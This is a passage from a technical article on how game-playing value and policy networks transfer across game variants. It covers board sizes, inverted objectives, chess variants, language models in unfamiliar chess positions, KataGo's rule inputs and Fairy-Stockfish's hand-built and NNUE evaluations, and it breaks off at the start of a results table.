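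The same caution applies to the most striking result, the 97 percent that the Minishogi network scored at Shogi. Minishogi has a five-by-five board and 10 types of piece per player in Ludii's description, while Shogi has a nine-by-nine board and 14 types. Much of what the network learned about the shared pieces probably carried over. But a network trained on Hasami Shogi, which has one type of piece and does not let players return captured pieces to the board, also scored 53 percent against the Shogi network. This suggests that the Shogi network was probably still weak after its 20 hours of training.

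### Inverted objectives and lasting harm

Misère Hex differs from ordinary Hex only in its objective. All five networks trained on ordinary Hex scored 0 percent in it, and the network trained on Misère Hex scored 0 percent on all five ordinary boards. The ordinary Hex networks failed even though the forward model supplied the correct payoffs and the search ran 800 iterations per move. The experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from the value output and how much from the policy output, which also favoured the wrong moves.

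Fine-tuning reversed the result for some of these networks. After 20 hours of fine-tuning, the network from 11×11 Hex beat the network trained only on Misère Hex in 98 percent of games. It may have kept a useful representation of which cells connect, since connections matter in both games. The network from 19×19 Hex won only 3 percent after the same fine-tuning, so whether earlier training helps depends on more than the inverted objective.

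Before fine-tuning, changing the shape of the board was almost as harmful. Networks transferred between square and hexagonal Breakthrough boards never scored above 3 percent, but they scored between 41 and 95 percent after fine-tuning. In Broken Line, a game of diagonal lines, changing the target from five in a row to six, or from six to five, seemed to do no harm, and the zero-shot scores were 50 and 47 percent. However, many of these games may have been draws, which would produce similar scores whatever the networks had learned.

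Most zero-shot transfers between distinct games failed. Among six games about completing lines, 27 of the 30 transfers scored below 5 percent. The other three were all transfers to Connect6, where the opponent may again have been weak because the board is large (19×19). Further training made most of these networks competitive, and three of them beat the Connect6 network in more than 90 percent of games.

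In Diagonal Hex, cells connect only diagonally, across the gap between two neighbours. Its channels match those of ordinary Hex exactly, yet 12 of the 30 transfers to Hex variants scored below 30 percent after fine-tuning, a clear case of negative transfer. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of connection may be too different. They also note that draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, so the value output starts with the wrong distribution of results. *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) likewise attributes such failures to differences in goals or best strategies, which remain even when the channels match.

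Such lasting harm was rarer between variants of the same game, where only six of the 150 transfers scored below 30 percent after fine-tuning. These comparisons favour the transferred networks, which had 40 hours of training in total against their opponents' 20. They show whether an existing network is a useful starting point, but not whether training on the old game is a better use of time than training longer on the new one. Each variant had only one network, so some results may also reflect a lucky or unlucky training run.

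### Later evidence on board size

The 2021 results are a baseline, and a journal version has since replaced that preprint. The journal version, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2023), presents the method as one for any pair of games in Ludii, which by then included more than 1,000. A short summary of that paper (Soemers and colleagues, 2024) again reports both successful zero-shot transfer and negative transfer.

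*AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2024) found the opposite pattern for board size. It trained networks on small and large boards for three games and used them with MCTS on both sizes. The table compares each transferred network with one of the same design trained on the test board.

| Game | Boards | Elo points lost, small to large | Elo points lost, large to small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 5×4 and 7×6 | 644 | 234 |
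| Gomoku | 6×6 and 9×9 | 413 | 119 |
| Othello | 6×6 and 8×8 | 535 | 144 |

In Fujita's experiments, transfer to a larger board was by far the worse direction. The training budget may explain much of the disagreement with the earlier result. Fujita gave every network 1,000 rounds of training, so those for large boards did not fall behind as they did with a fixed number of hours. This explanation is uncertain because the networks also had a different design and the boards were smaller.

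On the full Connect Four board, MCTS with 400 random rollouts per move, which needs no training, had a rating of 1516, while the network trained on the small board had 1202. In Gomoku on the larger board, the transferred network had 1553 and MCTS had 1161. A change of board size alone can therefore make a transferred network play worse than search without a network, depending on the game.

### A chess network without search

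Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how a network that does no search handles unfamiliar chess. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's best move in about 525 million positions from standard chess. The network receives a position as text and gives a probability to every possible move, including illegal ones, so it can choose an illegal move.

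Chess960 mainly tests how the network handles unfamiliar positions. Horde also changes the objective for one side, because White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black must capture them all. In each form of chess, the network played 500 tournament games against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, or of Fairy-Stockfish for Horde. It also played people and programs on Lichess.

| | Standard | Chess960 | Horde |
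|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in tournament games (%) | 99.92 | 99.36 | 95.96 |
| Place among six players | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Elo relative to the tournament average | 88 | −110 | −350 |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Lichess players it outranked (%) | 48.5 | 42.9 | 8.4 |

The legal-move rates are high, but errors add up over a game. If errors were independent, a player making 40 moves would attempt at least one illegal move in about 3 percent of standard games, 23 percent of Chess960 games and 81 percent of Horde games. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, the network still moved legally 90 percent of the time, but its move matched Stockfish's only 2 percent of the time. A network can therefore learn how pieces move well enough to make legal moves in strange positions without learning how to play those positions well.

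In Chess960, the network lost about 240 Elo points relative to the same five opponents in the tournament, but its Lichess rating hardly changed. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish plays standard chess and Chess960 the same way, by searching, whereas people also lose the benefit of openings and patterns they know. The Lichess rating compares the network with players who face a similar difficulty, so it can stay level even if the network plays worse. The tournament is therefore better evidence of a loss in strength. In the tournament's Chess960 games, Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side, so the loss is not confined to the opening.

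In Horde, the network won 31 of its 250 tournament games as White and 45 as Black. The paper's text gives 76 wins for Black, but its list of results shows that 76 is the total for both colours. Mészáros and colleagues point out that the network captured pieces when playing Black, as the new objective requires. That is weak evidence of adaptation, because capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too.

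The puzzle results were more favourable. The network solved 58.8 percent of familiar puzzles and 54.7 percent of puzzles with piece combinations that were absent from its training data. But pattern matching can help a model solve puzzles. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports that a model with 25 million parameters and no ability beyond chess puzzles did better on beginner puzzles than recent open-source language models trained on chess.

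In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied the 270-million-parameter network that Ruoss and colleagues had trained. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a chess concept from a network's internal numbers. Probes fitted to standard positions were less accurate on Chess960 positions for all six concepts. For knights on well-protected advanced squares, the accuracy of one type of probe fell from 84 to 72 percent. This suggests that the network represents the same concept somewhat differently in unfamiliar positions. But the Chess960 set had only 40 examples per concept, and a drop in a probe's accuracy does not measure a drop in playing strength.

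These chess results are only indirect evidence about value networks, because Mészáros and colleagues trained a policy network by imitation, and it has no value output that a search could use. A forward model would have prevented illegal moves, and a search might have avoided some of the network's mistakes. The Horde results cannot show how a value network trained on standard chess would score a position without a white king.

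### Language models in unfamiliar positions

A variant changes both the rules and the positions that arise, which makes it hard to tell which of the two causes a failure. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept the rules of standard chess and varied only how familiar the positions were. They used three sets of 500 positions:

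- Well-known positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- Positions after ten random moves by each side that do not occur in that database.
- Random arrangements of the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side.

The researchers asked language models for the best move and used Stockfish to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. The models in the table ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

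| | Well-known | After random moves | Random arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves (%) | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves (%) | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

The rise in illegal moves is the clearest sign that the models relied on familiar patterns, since the rules were the same in every position. Some of Claude's errors have a simpler cause, because 14.4 percent of all its answers did not contain a properly written move and Pleiss and colleagues counted these as illegal. The gap between the two models may also reflect general skill at chess. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated Gemini 3 Flash at 1297 and the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 at 236 in full games of standard chess.

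When Pleiss and colleagues raised GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, from minimal to moderate reasoning effort, its average loss fell from about 51 to 12 in well-known positions and from about 846 to 299 in random arrangements. In the random arrangements it used almost 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per position. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the ratio between the two losses grew from 16 to 25, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps models use existing knowledge. But the difference between the losses shrank from about 795 to 287, which also shows that reasoning made up for much of the model's unfamiliarity with the random arrangements.

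Leela Chess Zero combines a trained network with search and a forward model. With two seconds per position, it made no illegal moves, and its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three sets. This roughly fourteenfold range is close to GPT-5's ratio at minimal effort, so the random arrangements are probably harder or more punishing, and the ratio cannot measure memorisation alone. Leela's losses were still much smaller than GPT-5's. Its largest average loss was about half a pawn, while GPT-5 at moderate effort lost three pawns per move in the random arrangements.

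## Retraining networks, resizing them or giving them the rules

If a network fails under new rules, its developers can retrain it on the new game. They can also design one network for many variants, so that it accepts boards of different sizes or receives the current rules as input.

### AlphaZero's training loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, which learns a game without examples from human play. Its network starts with random weights, and the program then repeats two stages:

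1. **Self-play.** The program plays against itself, using MCTS guided by the current network. For each position it stores π, the share of the search's tries that went to each move. When the game ends, it adds the result z for the player whose turn it was.
2. **Learning.** Training adjusts the weights θ so that the network's move probabilities p come closer to π and its value v comes closer to z.

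The quantity that training reduces, for one position, is:

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The last term keeps the weights small. Suppose a search tried three moves 60, 30 and 10 times. The network had given each move a probability of one third and the position a value of 0.2, and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the second is 1.10. Training can reduce the first to 0 and the second to 0.90, its value when p equals π.

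The loop works because the network usually plays better with search than without it. Near the end of a game, the search reaches final positions and gets their true payoffs. The network learns to predict these payoffs, and later searches use its predictions to judge earlier positions. In reversed tic-tac-toe, the forward model supplies reversed results, so the same loop would train the network to avoid completing lines.

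Training a new network for each game takes a lot of computation. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, AlphaZero trained on each game for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. With 5,000 of Google's machine-learning chips, called TPUs, generating the games, this took 9 hours for chess, about 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The chess run therefore used about 45,000 TPU-hours, or about five years on a single chip.

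Weaker agents cost much less to train, and researchers now train them for large collections of new games. For *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), a language model wrote the rules and code for 1,000 two-player games for $1,162. The researchers then used self-play to train agents as opponents for language models in the generated games.

### Building a network from a GDL description

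AlphaZero needs input and output layers designed by hand for each game, and it can only play games in which two players have opposed interests, symmetrical roles and alternating turns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (Goldwaser and Thielscher, 2020) removed these restrictions with a program that builds its network from a description of the game in the Game Description Language (GDL).

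The program first converts the rules into a propositional network, a graph of true-or-false statements and the logical operations that connect them. The value of every node becomes an input to the neural network, and the tested games had between 1,000 and 5,000 nodes. Each hidden layer has half as many neurons as the one before, down to a final shared layer of 50. With 1,000 inputs, the layers have 1,000, 500, 250, 125, 62 and 50 neurons. A separate branch for each player then widens again and returns that player's move probabilities and expected payoff. Because each player has a separate payoff, the program can also learn cooperative games.

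In *Exploring a Learning Architecture for General Game Playing*, Gunawan, Ruan and colleagues (2020) built a similar program called GGPZero. Its only inputs are the facts that can be true in a state, such as "X holds the centre", and each hidden layer is as wide as the input. Both teams compared their programs to MCTS with random rollouts.

| Game | Goldwaser and Thielscher | GGPZero |
|---|---|---|
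| Tic-tac-toe | Not tested | 11 wins, 27 losses, 62 draws |
| Connect Four | Weaker than in Breakthrough | 56 wins, 43 losses, 1 draw |
| Breakthrough | 49 or 50 wins out of 50 | 86 wins, 14 losses |
| Pacman, one player against two ghosts | Better than MCTS, most clearly as the ghosts | Better than MCTS |
| Babel, three players building a tower together | Worse than MCTS | Average payoff 0.64, against 0.78 for MCTS |

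The networks helped most in Breakthrough, which has about 16 moves per position, compared with just under 7 in Connect Four. Random rollouts in Breakthrough are also long, so plain MCTS completes few of them. Goldwaser and Thielscher gave each side two seconds per move. When they instead allowed each side 200 simulations, which gave MCTS three to eight times as much time, the result hardly changed.

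GGPZero's advantage was less durable. The table shows its results with 50 simulations per move, but in Breakthrough, plain MCTS overtook even the most heavily trained version as Gunawan and colleagues raised the limit towards 300. The same happened as they raised the time limit towards three seconds. They describe the network as a compressed substitute for rollouts. It saves time when a program can run only a few simulations, but its errors remain when the program can run many. The type of network also affected how much training helped. In Connect Four, a convolutional network, which applies the same weights around every square, kept improving with training, while the fully connected one levelled off early.

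Goldwaser and Thielscher reached their Breakthrough result after 400 games of self-play, which took just over ten hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The program beat MCTS comfortably after an hour. They expected that faster code and parallel processing could shorten training to ten minutes of preparation time, although Stephenson and colleagues say the usual limit is much shorter.

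### Training within minutes

Maras, Kępa and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Knowledge-Free Deep Learning for General Game Playing (Student Abstract)*, tried to fit training into a short preparation period. Early self-play is poor because the network is still random, so they generated the training games with plain MCTS, which plays reasonably from the start and can run on many processor cores at once. They also dropped the policy network, so they didn't need to list all possible moves in advance. Their main network used attention, a mechanism that learns which squares affect each other without being given the board's layout.

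The table shows the results after 1,000 training games. Both sides ran 600 search iterations per move, so a score above 50 percent means the network's evaluations were better than single random rollouts.

| Game | Preparation time | Attention network (%) | Convolutional network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough, 6×6 | 45 seconds | 74 | 83 |
| English draughts | About 4 minutes | 54 | 60 |
| Reversi (Othello) | About 4 minutes | 28 | 21 |

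With up to two hours of game generation on 20 cores, the attention network averaged 75 percent across 13 games and board sizes, but scores depended strongly on board size. In Hex, the score fell from 83 percent on a 5×5 board to 76 percent on 7×7 and 10 percent on 9×9.

Comparing agents at equal numbers of iterations also favours the network. Maras and colleagues used a fast rule language in which a random rollout takes much less time than a network evaluation, so they note that equal time would favour plain MCTS. Against an opponent with ten times as many iterations, the attention network's average fell to 47 percent. GGPZero's forward model, by contrast, was slow, so using the network avoided many rule calculations. A faster forward model can therefore remove much of the reason to train a network.

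A network can also learn more from each game. Cohen-Solal (2020), in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, trained only a state evaluation and paired it with a form of minimax. The network learned from every position in the search tree, including the many that never occurred in the game. The resulting Hex programs surpassed Mohex 3HNN, the 2018 Computer Olympiad champion, on 11×11 and 13×13 boards. Cohen-Solal also tested final rewards that include a general measure such as mobility or the score, which gives the network the kind of hint that programmers put into hand-chosen features.

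A network can also be built without training. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes networks whose weights directly encode a ranked set of tactical priorities. The Connect Four network won more than 99 percent of its games against random players, and the Othello network won about 87 percent. Both lost all 1,600 games against alpha-beta search, including 800 Connect Four games in which the search looked only four moves ahead. These networks are effectively hand-built evaluations written as network weights, and they played without any search of their own.

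### Networks for any board size

*Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (Rigaux and Kashima, 2024) points out that a model trained on a 19×19 Go board cannot play on a 13×13 board. The obstacle is usually the network's last layers. Convolutional layers work on a board of any size, but AlphaZero's last layers have a separate weight for every square, so a layer built for the nine squares of tic-tac-toe cannot accept a board with 16.

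Global pooling keeps the number of inputs to the next layer the same on any board size by summarising each channel in a few numbers, such as its mean and maximum. Suppose a channel marks the squares where X could complete a line, and there is only one. The mean is 1/9 on a three-by-three board and 1/16 on a four-by-four board, while the maximum is 1 on both. In either case, the next layer receives two numbers from that channel.

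The Go program KataGo refines this idea, as described by Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Its networks play on boards from 9 to 19 squares wide. Besides the mean m of each channel, they calculate m × (b − 14)/10, where b is the width of the board. If the next layer gives these two numbers weights of w₁ and w₂, the mean has a total weight of:

w₁ + w₂ × (b − 14)/10

Training can therefore make a feature count for more on large boards than on small ones. In the layers that predict the result and the score, KataGo also multiplies the mean by ((b − 14)² − 10)/100, because scores grow with the area of the board. This factor lies between −0.10 and 0.15 for every board width b in the training range. On a board 25 squares wide it would be 1.11, over seven times the largest value in training. The network would still produce an output, but its training would give no reason to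 trust it.

Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv tested play far outside the training range with a graph neural network, which treats each square as a node connected to its neighbours. At every layer, each node combines its own numbers with the sum of its neighbours' numbers:

new h = f((1 + ε)h + Σ neighbours' h)

The function f and the constant ε are the same for every node, so a larger board needs no additional weights. An extra node connected to all the squares carries information across the board. Each square's node outputs the probability of playing there, and an average over all nodes gives the value of the position.

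In *Train on Small, Play the Large*, Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv (2021) trained this network for three days on Othello boards up to 8×8 and for two and a half days on Gomoku boards up to 9×9. They then played it against versions of AlphaZero trained on the large test boards for about ten times as long.

| Game | Test board | Graph network's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | 16×16 | 54 |
| Othello | 20×20 | 84 |
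| Gomoku | 17×17 | 100 |
| Gomoku | 19×19 | 100 |

The AlphaZero opponents were weak. They used a smaller network than the original, and the one for 19×19 Gomoku played badly against every opponent. A more informative comparison trained the same graph network for the same three days on the large board. In 16×16 Othello, that version scored 32 percent against an opponent with hand-written tactics, while the version trained on small boards scored 85 percent. The likely reason is again that a program completes more training games on a small board in the same time. Oppenhuis (2025), in *Curriculum Learning in the game of Go*, likewise proposes starting Go training on a small board to save computation.

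This approach suits games whose rules stay the same at every board size. It does not help when the objective changes, and Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv's version also requires each move to correspond to one square. They suggest that a chess move could instead correspond to a connection between two squares.

### Rules as an input

KataGo also varies the rules during training. Its network receives ten numbers that describe the game as a whole. Some record recent passes, and the others cover three rules:

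- komi, the points that the second player receives as compensation for moving second, typically 7.5
- which of three versions of the ko rule, which restricts repeated positions, is in force
- whether players may make suicide moves, which remove their own stones

The network converts these ten numbers into adjustments that it adds to the channels at every square, so it can value the same stones differently under different rules. If Black finishes seven points ahead on the board, Black wins by half a point with a komi of 6.5 and loses by half a point with a komi of 7.5. A network without komi as an input would have to give both cases the same value.

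The rules differed between training games and affected the results, so the network could reduce its errors only by using these inputs. With 11 board widths, three ko rules and two suicide rules, one network covers 66 combinations, not counting different values of komi.

KataGo's training also took relatively little computation. It ran for 19 days on about 27 graphics processors (GPUs), a total of 1.4 GPU-years. Wu estimates 74 GPU-years for ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, which KataGo beat in 239 of 400 games. Knowledge specific to Go accounted for part of this efficiency. Without the hand-designed input features and two small adjustments for the end of the game, reaching the same strength took about 1.55 times as much training. All the rated matches used a 19×19 board and a komi of 7.5, so they show that a network with varied training can be very strong at the standard game,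 but they do not measure its strength under the other 65 combinations.

These inputs cannot express every rule change, such as one that makes the player with fewer points the winner. A programmer could add an input for that rule, but the new input's weights would be untrained. An existing input can also fail if its value never varied during training.

*Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) tested AlphaZero on a game in which players try to make four in a row on a seven-by-seven board with one square blocked by a brick. The network had an input channel for the brick, but the brick was in the centre in every training game. The first player can always win with perfect play, and AlphaZero did so in the training layout after two weeks of training. When Tan and Motani moved the brick one row and one column away, AlphaZero failed to win as the first player, while MCTS with random rollouts and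 a two-move minimax search both succeeded. More search was not enough for AlphaZero in some layouts. Training with at least two brick positions made it more reliable in the remaining positions.

Networks can also learn several games at once. *AlphaViT* trained one network on Connect Four, Gomoku and Othello, with an extra input that identifies the game. The table compares its Elo rating with those of a single-game network of the same design, the study's own AlphaZero, and MCTS with 400 random rollouts per move. A dash marks an omitted comparison.

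| Game and board | Three-game network | One-game network | AlphaZero | MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, 7×6 | 1950 | 1846 | 2114 | 1516 |
| Gomoku, 9×9 | 2024 | 1966 | 2038 | 1161 |
| Othello, 8×8 | 1910 | 2017 | 1996 | 1373 |
| Connect Four, 5×4 | 1402 | – | 1769 | 1563 |
| Gomoku, 6×6 | 1656 | – | 1807 | 1680 |
| Othello, 6×6 | 1090 | – | 2034 | 1579 |

On the large boards it trained on, the three-game network was about as strong as the specialists. On the small boards, which it had not trained on, it was weaker than plain MCTS in all three games, although the difference in Gomoku is within the margin of error. The input that identifies the game is a label with no information about the rules, so the network could not use a label for a fourth game until it had trained on that game.

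A complete description of the rules would be more informative than a label. *Investigating Novel Representations and Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (Gunawan, 2022) converted GDL rules and the current state into a graph and trained one graph network on several games. The network predicted legal moves and next states accurately, and some of this ability transferred between games. But a forward model written in ordinary code already does both tasks. Using the text of the rules to predict which positions are good is harder.

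Another recent approach gives the rules to a separate system that writes the network. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), the system receives a game's source code and must produce a single agent for unseen levels of that game. The study covers 20 unpublished families of games and leaves games outside the system's instructions to future work, so it too concerns variation within known rules.

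### Pieces that change from match to match

Prismata is a commercial strategy game in which two players buy units that produce resources, attack or defend. Each match offers a standard set of units plus a random selection, so a useful evaluation has to work for combinations that may never have occurred before. *Machine Learning State Evaluation in Prismata* compares three ways to provide one:

- A hand-coded formula adds up the cost of each player's units and compares the totals.
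- A playout lets a simple scripted player finish the game for both sides and returns the result.
- A value network receives the number of units of each type and the resources that each player owns, along with whose turn it is.

The network trained on 500,000 games that the existing AI, Master Bot, played against itself with eight random units per match. These games supplied about 15 million positions, and training took almost 19 hours. The same search program then ran with each evaluation, with one second per move. The network played 6,400 games against each alternative.

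| Evaluation | Positions per second | Network's score against it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded formula | 8,010 | 66.4 |
| Scripted playout | 147 | 58.8 |
| Value network | 1,766 | – |

These scores correspond to leads of about 118 and 62 Elo points. The network was more than four times slower than the formula, but its better estimates outweighed the loss of speed. It was also 12 times faster than the playouts. The formula was a weak example of a hand-parameterised evaluation, since it used only costs and ignored how units work together. So the result doesn't show how the network would compare with a formula that had more features and fitted weights.

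The network can handle new combinations of units because every unit type has its own inputs, which are zero when nobody owns that unit. It has no inputs for a unit's properties, such as price or strength. These were fixed during training, so the network learned their effects only indirectly. Prismata's developers change unit properties every few months, and the study notes that such a change may require training from scratch, whereas the cost formula would use a new price immediately. The network's input also leaves out which units are for sale, so it gives the same value to two matches with the same armies but different units for sale.

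Producing new games would take most of the computing time needed for retraining. If Master Bot used its full three seconds on each of about 30 turns, 500,000 games would take 12,500 hours of processor time, compared with 19 hours for training the network.

### The cost of one variant and of one hundred

If every variant needs its own network, the cost grows in proportion to the number of variants:

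| Training run | One variant | One hundred variants |
|---|---|---|
| Maras and colleagues, generating games | Up to 40 core-hours | Up to 4,000 core-hours |
| Goldwaser and Thielscher, Breakthrough | 10 hours on a desktop computer | 1,000 hours, or six weeks |
| Wu, KataGo | 1.4 GPU-years | 140 GPU-years |
| AlphaZero, chess | 45,000 TPU-hours | 4.5 million TPU-hours, or about 510 TPU-years |

The rows differ in hardware and in the strength of the resulting player, so they show a range of budgets but can't be used to rank the methods. Training a small network does not always take more computation than fitting the weights of a hand-built evaluation. Fitting Texel's 400 weights took up to 96 core-hours, not counting the time spent playing the games.

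Training a network saves time overall only if the program plays enough games. Suppose training takes ten hours and the network then plays as well with two seconds per move as plain MCTS does with ten. It saves eight seconds per move, so it makes up the 36,000 seconds of training after 4,500 moves, or 225 games if it makes 20 moves in each. A program could play that many games within a day if the game is popular online, but would never do so for a competition game that appears only once.

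With a hundred variants, each needs 225 games of its own to make up for its training time. If the program plays 1,000 games spread evenly over them, each variant gets ten games and saves only about 4 percent of the time spent training its network. If a single network with rule inputs could learn all hundred variants in 30 hours, it would make up for its training time after 675 games across all the variants. KataGo's single network is evidence that this can be realistic for closely related rules. Training a separate network for each of its 66 combinations, with as much compute as that one network used, would take 92 GPU-years, though networks for small boards would need less.

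The comparison also depends on human time. If adjusting a formula by hand takes four hours, adjusting it for a hundred variants takes ten working weeks, whereas retraining runs unattended and can be split across many computers. Adjusting weights by hand is therefore most attractive for a few variants or for a change that must take effect the same day, while automatic fitting or a shared network is better suited to a long list of variants. Where playing strength matters most, time saved is an incomplete measure, because on a large board plain MCTS may never match a well-trained network, even with extra seconds of search.

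## Fairy-Stockfish: one engine, two kinds of evaluation

Fairy-Stockfish can run the same search with either a hand-built evaluation or a network, so it allows a direct comparison of the two. Fabian Fichter developed it from Stockfish to play regional, historical and newly invented chess variants, and it supplied the opponents in the Horde tournament of Mészáros and colleagues.

Fairy-Stockfish has a large hand-parameterised evaluation, which chess programmers call "classical" or "handcrafted". It also has an NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), a small value network that an ordinary processor can update quickly after each move.

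### Defining a variant

A user describes a new variant in a text file, and the engine loads it without recompiling. Fairy-Stockfish's *Custom Variants* gives the example of chess with archbishops in place of bishops. An archbishop moves like either a bishop or a knight, as did the piece that Elkies asked Pell about. Apart from its name, which is changed here, the whole definition is:

```
[archchess:chess]
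archbishop = a
bishop = -
promotionPieceTypes = nrqa
startFen = rnaqkanr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNAQKANR w KQkq - 0 1
```

The variant inherits every rule of chess that the file doesn't change. The next lines add the archbishop, remove the bishop and list the pieces a pawn can become. The last line sets up the board row by row, with capital letters for White.

Such files can be short because the engine treats a variant as a combination of general settings. According to RainRat's *New Variant Cheat Sheet* (2024), Connect Four needs one setting for how pieces drop and another for the length of the winning line. If no setting covers a rule, a programmer has to write new code before the engine can play the variant with either evaluation.

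### Piece values and the winning condition

The 2020 source code of Fairy-Stockfish stores two values for each built-in piece type, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame. The archbishop is one of these, so the variant above has piece values even if nobody has ever played it.

The engine then adjusts the stored values to the variant's rules. Pieces that slide any distance gain value on larger boards. A rook's value rises by a sixth on a ten-by-ten board and falls by a sixth on a six-by-six board, while a knight's stays the same. Other adjustments depend on what players may do or how they win. The table applies the middlegame formulas to three invented stored values (v) on a standard-sized board.

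| Rule | Adjusted value | v = 120 | v = 800 | v = 2,520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players can return captured pieces to the board | 3500v / (7000 + v) | 59 | 359 | 926 |
| Players may not give check | 2000v / (3500 + v) | 66 | 372 | 837 |
| A set number of checks wins | v(40000 + v) / 41000 | 117 | 796 | 2,613 |
| Losing all one's pieces wins | −v / 8 | −15 | −100 | −315 |

The first formula roughly halves the value of a weak piece and reduces the value of a strong piece by a larger fraction. The last formula applies whenever the variant file contains that winning condition, so users who invent a new kind of losing chess don't have to reverse any signs by hand.

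The reversed values are still crude. In the table, the strongest piece counts 21 times as much as the weakest both before and after the reversal, but Pav found that a queen in Antichess counts only 1.4 times as much as a pawn. For the endgame, the code halves the negative value again for pieces that can't capture by sliding, such as knights and pawns, which widens the gap between them and the queen. Refitting the weights to games played under the new rules could correct these proportions.

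The engine also gives each piece a bonus or penalty for its square. Knights, bishops, rooks and queens have their own tables, but a less common piece such as the archbishop gets a general formula:

5 × (2f + r − 8)

Here f is the number of squares between the piece and the nearest side edge, and r is the number between it and the nearest end of the board. On a standard board this gives −40 in a corner and 5 in the centre. The formula scores central squares higher, and it stays the same whatever the winning condition.

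Users can also invent a piece by writing out its moves. The 2020 table of values has no entry for such a piece, and the obvious substitute is to estimate its value from its mobility, as Metagamer does. This estimate needs each piece's steps and slides, which the code already records.

### How NNUE works

Yu Nasu introduced NNUE for shogi in 2018, and other programmers later brought it to chess. The network takes a list of yes-or-no inputs. In the HalfKP design, each input stands for one combination of a king's square, the type and colour of another piece, and that piece's square. Standard chess has 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 such combinations, of which at most 30 are true at a time. The network uses the list twice, once for each king.

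Every input has its own list of weights, and the first layer adds up the lists for all the inputs that are true. Suppose each list contained only two numbers and the current total were (10, 4). A knight then moves from a square whose list is (3, −1) to one whose list is (1, 2). The program subtracts the old list and adds the new one, which gives (8, 7) without adding up the other pieces again. When a king moves, all the inputs that involve its square change, so the program recalculates that king's total from scratch. The remaining layers are small enough to calculate in full each time.

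Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, a documentation page that also covers evaluation, estimates that NNUE roughly halves the number of positions Stockfish can search per second. The gain in accuracy far outweighs the lost speed. In Fairy-Stockfish, though, the network is faster than the hand-built evaluation, because the code for unusual rules slows the network down much less.

The network's inputs still depend on the rules. Fairy-Stockfish's developers generalised the network to allow other board sizes, other pieces and captured pieces that return to play. They had to change the design again for variants that don't give each side one royal king, such as Antichess and Horde, because HalfKP describes every piece in relation to a king. In those games the winning condition affects both what the network can take as input and what it should predict.

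### Training a network for one variant

Each variant needs its own network file. If a user selects a variant that has no file, the engine uses the hand-built evaluation.

The training positions usually come from the engine's own games. Programmers begin each game with a few random moves to get a wide range of positions, then let the engine play itself at a fixed, shallow search depth. They store each position with its search score and train the network to predict that score from the position alone. In the forum discussion *NNUE training set generation*, McMonigle describes this method as part of how Stockfish's developers produced their data.

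In a new variant, the hand-built evaluation can provide the scores used to train the first network. The network can become better than the hand-built evaluation because the scores include the results of searching several moves ahead. If the hand-built evaluation doesn't account for a trap that a search four moves deep would find, the network can learn to recognise it without searching. The engine can then use the first network to play new games, which produce better scores for training a second one.

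This takes a lot of positions. Witek, a chess programmer quoted in *Generating your own datasets* (lithander, 2023), considered 1.5 million positions far too few and gained over 100 Elo points by going from 80 million to 800 million. Witek could generate about a million games in 24 hours. If each game supplies 80 positions, generating 80 million takes one day and 800 million takes ten, not counting training. A volunteer could manage this for a favourite variant, but it would be excessive for one invented for an evening.

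### Strength under each evaluation

According to Fairy-Stockfish's *Playing strength* page, the engine usually plays at master level without adaptation, even in user-defined variants it has never encountered. The page doesn't give test results, and "master level" is hard to define for a game without master players. The claim also applies only to games that the engine's settings can express, most of which resemble chess.

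Shogi gives the clearest comparison of the two evaluations. With NNUE, Fairy-Stockfish would be rated around 3800 on the list for shogi engines. With the hand-built evaluation, the project estimates a rating of about 2700, the level of a top amateur or professional human player. That 1,100-point difference gives the stronger side an expected score of 99.8 percent. Neither rating comes with a margin of error, but the difference is too large for a modest error to matter.

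The project also lists results for the hand-built evaluation against other engines. In the selection below, a positive number means Fairy-Stockfish did better. Multi-variant Stockfish is a separate version of the engine that supports the variants on Lichess.

| Variant | Opponent | Elo difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
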